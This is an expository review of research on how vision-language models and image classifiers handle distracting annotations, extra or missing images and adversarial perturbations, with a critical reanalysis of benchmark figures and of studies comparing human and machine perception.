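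### True notes added to diagrams

Nothing in Idis says outright that the added object matters. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added notes that look as if they belong to the problem. Their test, Distract-Bench, uses maths, science and general questions with pictures from three existing datasets. They set four constraints on a distractor:

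1. It has an obvious meaning, unlike noise or blur.
2. It is factually correct and looks plausible in the picture.
3. It is irrelevant to the question and does not affect the right answer.
4. It may lead to a dead end or a plausible wrong answer, but this is optional.

In one item, the model must choose the group of cats that fits a description of five kittens with particular coats and ears. The answer is D, and the distractor is a red ring around option C, labelled "Five Cats". Option C does show five cats, but they don't fit the rest of the description, so a model that checks only the number will choose C.

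Annotators made the first 100 distractors by hand. GPT-5.5 used these as patterns to write instructions for further edits, which an image generator carried out. Human experts checked every result against the constraints and kept 506 items. This check was more thorough than most of the automatic tests received, but the experts judged whether the answer should stay the same without having other people solve the altered problems.

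Some of the items that passed are doubtful. In one, the question is whether a function shown as a horizontal line, $f(x) = c$, is even, meaning that $f(-x) = f(x)$ throughout its domain. The original answer is yes, but the added note restricts the function to $x \ge 0$. A function with no values for negative $x$ is not even, so the note changes the answer. In another item, the question is how many complete sleep cycles a chart shows, and the note correctly mentions five periods of REM sleep. Six of eight models answered 5 instead of 4. This note is relevant to the question, since a cycle normally includes a REM period.

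Sun and colleagues tested ten models, the newest from 2025. The table lists six of them, with the shares of right and of wrong answers that mention the note.

| Model | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note | Right answers mentioning note | Wrong answers mentioning note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2% | 69.4% | 21.9% | 36.8% |
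| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (reasoning) | 85.0% | 81.0% | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 9.1% | 53.4% |

OpenVLThinker is one of five reasoning models in the study trained from Qwen2.5-VL. All five lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL itself lost 6.3. Blur, noise and similar damage to the picture produced no such difference on the same 506 questions, so the extra loss probably comes from how the reasoning models use what they see rather than from poorer perception.

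Items like the one about the even function may exaggerate this difference. Qwen2.5-VL ignored the note and gave the original answer, while four of its reasoning versions considered the note and concluded that the function was not even. The test would count their better reading as an error. Nobody has published how many of the 506 items have this fault.

The mentions suggest that notes often entered the reasoning behind wrong answers, but counting them overstates how many errors the notes caused. GPT-5 mentioned the note in nearly 60 wrong answers, but it got only 18 more questions wrong with the notes than without them, so it would probably have got many of the 60 wrong anyway.

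### Extra pictures beside the right one

It is hard to test whether a model has found the relevant part of a single picture, but with several pictures the tester can ask which one matters. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, each question answerable from one picture, and added one to five other pictures to each. A typical question, "Where is the wineglass?", comes with one picture that shows the glass and five that can't be used to answer it. For most datasets, the researchers used existing labels or a vision-language model to reject extra pictures that might support an answer.

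One extra picture lowered the average accuracy of three open models from 2024 and 2025 by 3.7 points, and five lowered it by 13.3. The models were Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Solid black pictures of the same size lowered average accuracy by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from what the extra pictures showed and not from the longer input.

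*SeekJudge* (2026) found a similar effect when a Qwen3-VL-8B model judged from screenshots whether a program had completed a task. The model's F1 score fell from 68 to 61 as other screenshots were added to the decisive one, but adding noise images of equal length did not lower it. Easy questions can hide this effect. In *MoGround* (2026), an irrelevant picture almost never changed the models' answers to questions that depended on a text, but the models already answered more than 99% of those questions correctly.

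#### Finding the right picture

Huynh and colleagues asked the models which picture a question was about. With five extra pictures, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly between 82% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. They then compared three conditions: all the pictures, all the pictures with the right one named in the prompt, and only the picture the model had chosen. An answer counted as right only if the model gave it for every ordering of the options.

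| Dataset | Right picture alone | Five extra pictures | Right picture named | Only the chosen picture kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (sizes of objects) | 70.7% | 36.4% | 53.0% | 70.3% |
| What'sUp (positions) | 92.2% | 52.7% | 70.1% | 81.0% |
| CV-Bench (counting and space) | 72.0% | 60.4% | 37.7% | 68.9% |
| MIMIC (counting) | 68.0% | 62.7% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 50.6% | 44.7% | 21.4% | 47.1% |

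The clearest evidence that extra pictures interfere even when a model can find the right one comes from CLEVR. Qwen2.5-VL found the right picture 99.4% of the time, but its score fell by almost half when extra pictures were present. Telling it which picture to use recovered about half of the loss, and removing the extra pictures recovered nearly all of it.

Averaged over the five datasets, naming the right picture recovered none of the loss, which Huynh and colleagues take as evidence that interference goes well beyond selection errors. But on three datasets, naming the picture made the scores much worse. The prompt that named it also changed the answering instructions, which the researchers did not test with the right picture alone. On CV-Bench, the score with just one extra picture was 41.7% under this prompt and 68.6% under the ordinary one, so the wording itself may have lowered the scores.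 This is less of a concern for CLEVR, where the same prompt gave 68.2% with one extra picture.

LLaVA-OneVision seemed to have the opposite problem. With five extra pictures, it chose the right one only 26% to 34% of the time, and it tended to choose the second picture wherever the right one was. But it answered 57.5% of MIMIC's counting questions correctly, compared with 66.7% without extra pictures, even though it chose the right picture for only 34% of them. It probably often used the right picture without being able to identify it, so a wrong choice is weaker evidence of a selection failure than it seems.

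#### Cutting the connections

The researchers next looked for the route by which the extra pictures reach the answer in Qwen2.5-VL. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ in one of the model's 28 layers, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij} + m_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\,s_{ik} + m_{ik}}}$$

Normally $m_{ij}$ is zero for every token $j$ that token $i$ can attend to. In a knockout experiment, the tester sets $m_{ij}$ to minus infinity for chosen pairs, which makes their attention weights zero. Token $i$ then receives no information directly from token $j$, while the model's parameters stay the same.

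Huynh and colleagues tried this on 2,323 questions that the model got wrong only after five extra pictures were added, and on 4,118 that it still got right. The table shows the effect of cutting different connections in layers 9 to 17.

| Connections cut | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| From extra pictures to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From extra pictures to the question and other text after the pictures | 47% | 5% |
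| From extra pictures to the final position, where the answer appears | 3% | 2% |
| From everything earlier to each picture | 10% | 57% |

Most of the errors that can be corrected in these layers therefore come through the text. The question's words pick up information from the wrong pictures, and the answer then draws on those words. Cutting the direct connections from those pictures to the answer hardly helped, because the final position gets more than 90% of its input from text. Cutting the same text connections corrected only 19% of the errors when done in the early layers and 7% when done in the late layers.

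Even when the model couldn't read the extra pictures in any layer, 24% of the errors remained, so the pictures' content can't explain those errors. The extra pictures still take up positions in the sequence, and that may be enough to change some answers. The small losses with black pictures also suggest this.

#### Training for consistent answers

A knockout is no practical remedy, because the tester must already know which pictures to cut off. Huynh and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answer with and without extra pictures. They used 12,708 questions from other datasets, each with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 extra pictures, and minimized

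$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{\lambda}{4} \sum_{N \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \mathrm{KL}\,(p_0 \,\|\, p_N)$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers. In the second, $p_0$ is the probabilities the model gives the options when it sees only the right picture, and $p_N$ is the probabilities it gives them when it also sees $N$ extra pictures. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p_N$ departs from $p_0$. The best results came with $\lambda = 1$.

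With five extra pictures, training with the consistency term raised the average score on the five test datasets from 51.4% to 67.0%. Most of this gain came from practice with extra pictures, since the same training without the term reached 64.1%. The term had almost no effect on the model's sensitivity to extra pictures. Adding five lowered the original model's score by 19.3 points, compared with 7.9 for the model trained without the term and 7.8 for the model trained with it. The term raised scores with and without extra pictures by almost the same amount, partly because it prevented a loss on the MIMIC counting questions, where training without it had lowered the score on single pictures from 68.0% to 61.2%.

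## Answering without the picture or the passage

A model that still answers correctly after a tester adds a distractor to a picture may have examined the added object and disregarded it. It may also have ignored the picture and answered from the wording of the question, which would make it look robust in any test that changes only the picture. Distractor tests therefore need a control in which the tester asks the same questions without the picture, or without the passage in a reading test. If accuracy stays high, the model can answer many items from surface cues in the wording or facts learned in training, whereas a drop to the level of guessing means the wording alone is not enough.

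Researchers use two versions of this control. They can train a separate model that never receives the picture or passage, to find out how well a model can do from the wording alone. Or they can remove the input only when testing a finished model, to find out how well that model does without it.

### Reading tests without the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran models on five reading tests without either the passage or the real question. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, a model without the story scored 55.7%, while the same kind of model with the story scored 52.5%. On 14 of bAbI's 20 artificial tasks, a model given the passage and a random question got more than half the answers right.

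SQuAD was much harder to answer from partial input. QANet, a leading model in 2018, scored 79.1 F1 with the passage and the question, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage. The models that Jia and Liang tested with AddSent could hardly have averaged 75 on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs without using the text, so their errors on AddSent came from how they used it.

The 4.0 figure applies only to a model that was trained on SQuAD and has to pick its answer from a text. Current language models may already know many of the answers, so testers need to repeat the control for each model, as Yun and colleagues did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on CRiT-QA.

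### Two pictures for each question

In the original VQA (visual question answering) dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began with "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began with "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and seldom asked about things that weren't there. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) sought to make answers harder to guess from the question alone by pairing each question with a second picture that gave it a different answer.

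For VQA v2, crowdworkers saw a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original. They picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. When the answers for the two pictures differ, a program that ignores the pictures must get at least one wrong. But workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of the pairs the most common new answer was the same as the old one.

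The accuracy of MCB, one of the models that Xu and colleagues later attacked with pixel changes, fell from 60.4% on the original questions to 54.2% on the balanced ones. The accuracy of a model that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. MCB's lead stayed at 12 to 13 points, which suggests that its accuracy fell because it lost cues in the wording, and that the pictures helped it about as much as before.

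Balancing the data did not completely remove the prior. After training on the balanced data, the question-only model still scored 43.0%, compared with 59.1% for MCB. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) points out that answer patterns learned from the training set still help on the test set. It instead tests models on questions whose usual answers differ from those in training.

### Descriptions of absent pictures

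In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi and colleagues applied the control to commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers first sent the models 200 questions about pictures, such as a request to interpret a chest X-ray, without attaching a picture or mentioning that it was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. More than 60% of the replies did neither, and the researchers call these mirages. GPT-5 wrote a report describing normal lungs, and Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

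Models noticed the missing picture more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through programming interfaces. In both, mirages were more common when a line announced one attachment, which gave the model a false reason to expect a picture but no basis for describing one.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the pictures or videos, and calculated a mirage score:

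$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Without the pictures, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The multiple-choice instructions required them to select an option, so these runs measure how well a model can do with only the text when it has to answer. They don't show whether it would have noticed the missing picture if it had been allowed not to answer.

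ReXVQA is a test about chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the test's training questions and answers without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed both the commercial models and radiologists. It had learned how the wording of the questions and options correlates with the correct answers, which would not help diagnose a patient. The comparison therefore reveals a fault in the test and is weak evidence about the radiologists' skill.

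#### Guessing and hidden cues

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without pictures. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they compared when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5. They conclude that a model behaving as if it had a picture picks up cues that it does not use when it knows it is guessing. If so, test designers who look for weak questions by asking models to guess will miss some of them. But the new prompt also asked for a written reason and kept the original instruction to answer from the picture, which could explain part of the drop.

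Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found that the answer options can supply such cues. They selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the pictures and 66.3% with them. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with answers taken from other questions. Without pictures, GPT-5 fell to 20.0%, although the right answer was still an option. It had apparently relied on the particular combination of options rather than simply memorizing which answer belonged to which question. With pictures, it rose to 90.9%, because the new wrong options were easy to rule out.

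GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without pictures because it often refused to answer. A low score can therefore reflect caution, which a user would want.

### Subtracting chance from the mirage score

Lucky guesses inflate the mirage score. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right with pictures and 60% without. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 75%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model scored 55 points above chance with pictures and 35 without, which means it kept only 64% of its above-chance accuracy. The distortion is greatest for models that do badly with pictures. A model that scores 30% with pictures and 25% without has a mirage score of 83%, although without pictures it does no better than guessing.

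*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with the formula

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with images, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the plain ratios on two benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse, were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.85. The corrected values were 0.27 and 0.66. The two BLINK figures together imply that the model scored only about 1.3 times the chance level even with the pictures, so its plain ratio was bound to be high.

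Asadi and colleagues published the figures needed to apply the same correction to three models on three of their benchmarks. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, with chance set at 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the medical and microscopy tests.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Plain ratio | Chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
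| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

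The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%, which is still high for tests of image understanding. Gemini 3 Pro did best with images and worst without them on all three tests. Asadi and colleagues write that every model they tested scored more points without images than it gained when images were added. But an uncorrected ratio below 50% means that the model gained more from the images than it scored without them, and Gemini 3 Pro is below 50% on two of the tests. The discrepancy may come from separate runs.

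Lucky guesses can't explain every case where a model keeps much of its accuracy without the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* also used questions without answer options, where guesses are rarely right. With the images removed, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on these questions, and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

### How B-Clean selects questions

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair existing benchmarks with a procedure called B-Clean:

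1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
4. Run all the models with images on the questions that are left.

Without the optional step, this removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% in MicroVQA. Chance would account for much of this removal. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^3 = 58\%$ of four-option questions and $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of five-option ones. Asadi and colleagues warn that a high removal rate does not by itself make a benchmark bad.

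The ranking of the models changed on two of the three cleaned tests, which the researchers take as a sign that answers from text had inflated the old rankings. But Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and only the models in second and third place switched. On the 428 remaining questions of MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions, which is too small a difference to support a ranking.

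Repeating the run without images would separate luck from reliable cues. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks about pictures and other media. The model scored 53.6% with the media and 6.6% without. In three attempts without the media, it solved 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. B-Clean could discard any of the 67, depending on which attempt it used, while a rule requiring success on every attempt would discard only 4. The low score also shows that test designers can write questions that a very strong model cannot answer from the text. Without the media, GPT-6 Astra still made up details. When asked whether a seated musician could touch the director, it replied that the director was too far away.

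### Whether the picture counts when it is there

A model that can answer a question without the picture may still use the picture when it has one, just as a doctor who can guess a diagnosis from a patient's history may still look at the X-ray. High accuracy without pictures therefore shows only that the test can't prove a model uses them, not that the model ignores them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, presenting the study as evidence that these models don't understand the visual world. He expects jobs that depend on such understanding to be safe until new techniques arrive. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images, and their results on the cleaned MMMU-Pro show that models do use them. None of the three models had answered these questions correctly without images, but they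 got 67% to 73% right with them. On the cleaned MicroVQA they scored only 15% to 23%, about what guessing would give, so either the images helped little there or the text led the models to a wrong option.

A more direct test is to swap in a picture that changes the right answer. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 medical questions, choosing for each a new picture that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues see the drops as a sign that the models rely on learned links between pictures and answers.

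The same figures also show that the pictures mattered. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question and get at most one right, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's scores add up to 135%, so it must have answered both versions correctly, changing its answer with the picture, for at least 35% of the questions. The minimum for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 28%. In the remaining cases, the models may have repeated their old answers, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read. Counting how often each model repeated its old answer would help distinguish these explanations.

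### Looking for mirages in internal states

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used probes to try to detect whether a model was answering from the picture. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's internal vectors. The study used two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

Nobody can observe directly whether an answer came from the picture, so the researchers used a rule of thumb. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and "non-mirage-like" if its response without the picture was that it could not answer. To keep the probes from learning the topics of the questions, they used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each question four times and looked for questions whose different phrasings produced both labels.

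The simplest probes trained on these pairs used the models' main vectors and were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers always did worse, but sometimes by only one to three points. Another kind of probe was given the difference between the vectors with and without the picture, and it was right 71% to 97% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the label depends on what the model does without the picture, and this probe had information from that run.

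The labels are the main weakness. A model that uses the picture but reaches the same answer it would have guessed without it is labeled mirage-like. The probes may therefore detect which questions a model will answer without a picture, rather than whether it used the picture it had.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other, it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. They base this on differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose wording gives few clues to the answer. On that set, the question text made Ovis less confident of the right answer on average. According to the abstract, the false pictures are in the model's visual representations, but the researchers detected no signal in the image encoder or the projector. If false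 pictures exist, they probably arise in the language part of the model. The researchers did not change the internal vectors to test for a causal effect, and they present the two kinds as a hypothesis.

### Blank pictures, wrong pictures and learning to decline

Later tests gave models a black or unrelated picture instead of no picture. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that were each shown with their own picture, a different picture of the same kind, a picture of another kind and a black image. The models answered between 76% and 100% of the items with an unsuitable picture. The paper reports these results as mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, which are shares of all the items. The highest possible rate is 75%, because a quarter of the items had the right picture.

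Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. A model in training receives a penalty that grows as it gives the right answer a lower probability. They compare the lowest average penalty possible with the picture, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$, to the lowest possible from the question alone, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

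The right-hand side is the information that the picture $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If a question leaves two equally likely answers and the picture settles which is right, the picture adds 1 bit. If the wording makes one of the two answers 95% likely, the picture adds only about 0.29 bits, and a model that ignores it loses little. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so training never penalizes a model for inventing a picture.

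In the main stage of their remedy, the model sees each training question with the right picture and with three unsuitable ones, and learns to decline to answer when the picture is unsuitable. Their judge compares each reply with a caption of the picture the model received, so a reply that correctly describes the wrong picture does not count as a mirage. Across ten open models, the mirage rate on unsuitable pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. People also found these difficult. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such items, compared with 13 of 140 items with a blank image.

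The training also made models decline some questions they should have answered. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model wrongly declined to answer for between 3.5% and 25% of suitable pictures.

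## People given the same altered images

Researchers often take a model's error on an altered picture as a sign that it sees differently from people. This holds only if people do not make the same error, which many researchers, including Xu and colleagues, assume without testing. Other researchers have since shown people altered pictures, and whether people make the same errors depends a good deal on what the researchers asked.

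### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds, each followed by a burst of random patterns. People then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers computed the perturbations on ten image classifiers at once, after adding a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Pixel values could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, twice the limit in the 2026 tests of commercial models. Viewers could see a change this large, but the researchers judged that someone with enough time would generally still name the right animal.

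Any visible noise might cause a few extra errors, so as a control Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upside-down version changed the answers of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright version succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright version, but only by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). That interval comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by many of the same researchers.

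In another condition, neither label was right. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the label that the perturbation favoured more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognise. The bias was clear only in the quicker answers.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with more time may resist such changes through feedback connections in the brain, which the classifiers lack. But in a follow-up by Veerabadran and colleagues, 50 people with no time limit still made more errors on the perturbed cats and dogs than on the control pictures (13.5% against 8.9%), a gap within the range found under time pressure. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that such large changes may hide details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and that an upside-down perturbation would leave those details visible.

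### The more cat-like of two pictures

To avoid this problem, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they picked the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Guessing would again give 50%.

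People followed the perturbation more often than that, by 5 to 7 percentage points on average over the four sizes of change. With changes of only 2 levels, they followed it on 52% of trials. A network not used to compute the perturbations followed it on 85.3%.

Choosing the more cat-like omelette is very different from calling an omelette a cat. Let $c(x)$ be how strongly picture $x$ reminds someone of a cat, and $o(x)$ how strongly it reminds them of an omelette. The two responses require different things:

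$$\text{choosing } x_1 \text{ over } x_2:\; c(x_1) > c(x_2) \qquad\qquad \text{calling } x_1 \text{ a cat}:\; c(x_1) > o(x_1)$$

The first can hold even when both copies look almost nothing like a cat. If $c$ is 0.02 for one copy and 0.01 for the other, while $o$ is 0.95 for both, a person should pick the copy with the higher $c$ and still call it an omelette. Neither answer is a mistake, because neither copy shows a cat. Only misnaming the omelette would show that the perturbation had fooled people.

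Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to classify single altered pictures, who made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 levels. Still, the bias in the paired test is evidence that people are faintly sensitive to some of the patterns that influence classifiers, including some that look like noise. This qualifies the idea that people don't see such predictive patterns at all, though the patterns affect human judgement far less than they affect classifiers.

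### Guessing what a machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some images. In most of their eight experiments, people had to guess those answers. About 200 people took part in each of the first seven experiments, and 400 in the last. There was no time limit.

Many of the images were patterns that a program had generated from scratch and adjusted until a classifier confidently labeled them. The classifier labeled one golden blob a "bagel". These patterns have no correct label, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. The last three experiments used altered versions of recognizable things: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a changed surface texture.

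Zhou and Firestone reported that 98% of people in the first experiment agreed with the machine more often than chance. When people had to choose among 48 labels, the figure was about 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this way of counting hides how often people disagreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with one. Under this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing.

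Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people gave the machine's answer:

| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
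| Coloured static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a changed texture | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Not one of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on half of the images.

In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random alternative labels with ones that could also fit the image. For a bright orange curve that a classifier had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were now "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten patterns, people agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time with these alternatives and 49.8% with random ones, against 25% for guessing. The classifier had chosen from all 1,000 of its labels with more than 99% confidence. With random alternatives,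 people had apparently used colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels. When the researchers made new static-like images and asked people which of three matched a label, agreement was at chance.

These experiments refute the claim that people can decipher any image that misleads a classifier. But the researchers picked the competing labels because they were hard to rule out, so neither 28.5% nor 74.2% is a typical level of agreement. The above-chance results still hold for many of the original images, and some of those plainly resemble the machine's label, such as a pattern labeled a chain-link fence.

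Zhou and Firestone's explanation for the agreement also still holds, and it is a reason not to say that people were fooled. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Someone who guesses "milk can" for a subway train with an odd patch in the corner still sees a train. The classifiers had to choose one label from a list, so they could not express this difference. A vision-language model answers in text and can describe both the train and the patch, so leaving out the train is harder to excuse.

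The two sides also disagree about why some perturbations affect only machines. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the human eye may be unable to detect very fine changes. If so, people and machines need not differ in how they recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that classifiers also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as a different colour or an unusual pose.

### Small changes that people do misname

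Pixel changes generated with a suitable network can make people misname a picture. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared changes generated with ordinary classifiers and changes generated with classifiers trained on adversarial examples. They showed 119 people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds and had them choose among nine labels, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab", so guessing would be right 11% of the time.

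The largest changes in the main comparison averaged about 20 levels out of 255, roughly the limit that Xu and colleagues set in their attack on MCB and N2NMN. Perturbations from the ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. Those from a robust classifier led people to give an answer other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong label, people chose it 60% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original label. Misleading people took changes about twice as large as misleading a similar robust classifier.

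It is less certain that these people were wrong, because the altered pictures may not be valid test items. If most people see a crab in a picture that used to show a dog, the picture may now look enough like a crab that "dog" is a poor answer. Elsayed and colleagues relied on the judgement of people with unlimited time to rule this out, but 800 milliseconds is too short for a careful inspection.

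Smaller changes can raise the same doubt. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a change of at most 8 levels per pixel value led both the model and human observers to call a picture of a house a road. Counting the model's answer as an error would penalize it for agreeing with people. A pixel limit does not guarantee that an item is valid, so testers need to ask people what the altered picture shows.

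Gaziv and colleagues' results could suggest that a robust classifier interprets images much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using 1,008 computer-generated pictures. They gave two robust classifiers different target labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched for a single picture that each classifier would confidently assign to its own target. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

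Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design forces an average of about 50%, because anyone who agrees with one classifier in a pair must disagree with the other. Seventeen other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training therefore leaves a substantial gap between classifiers and people, at least on pictures chosen to divide classifiers.

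### Comparisons with vision-language models

The experiments so far used classifiers. Most of the human evidence on pixel changes that mislead commercial vision-language models is about whether people notice the changes. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looked at 25 pictures altered with M-Attack-v2, mixed with 25 unaltered ones, and tried to pick out the altered ones. They identified 42% of the altered pictures when the changes were up to 16 levels and 27.4% when they were up to 8.

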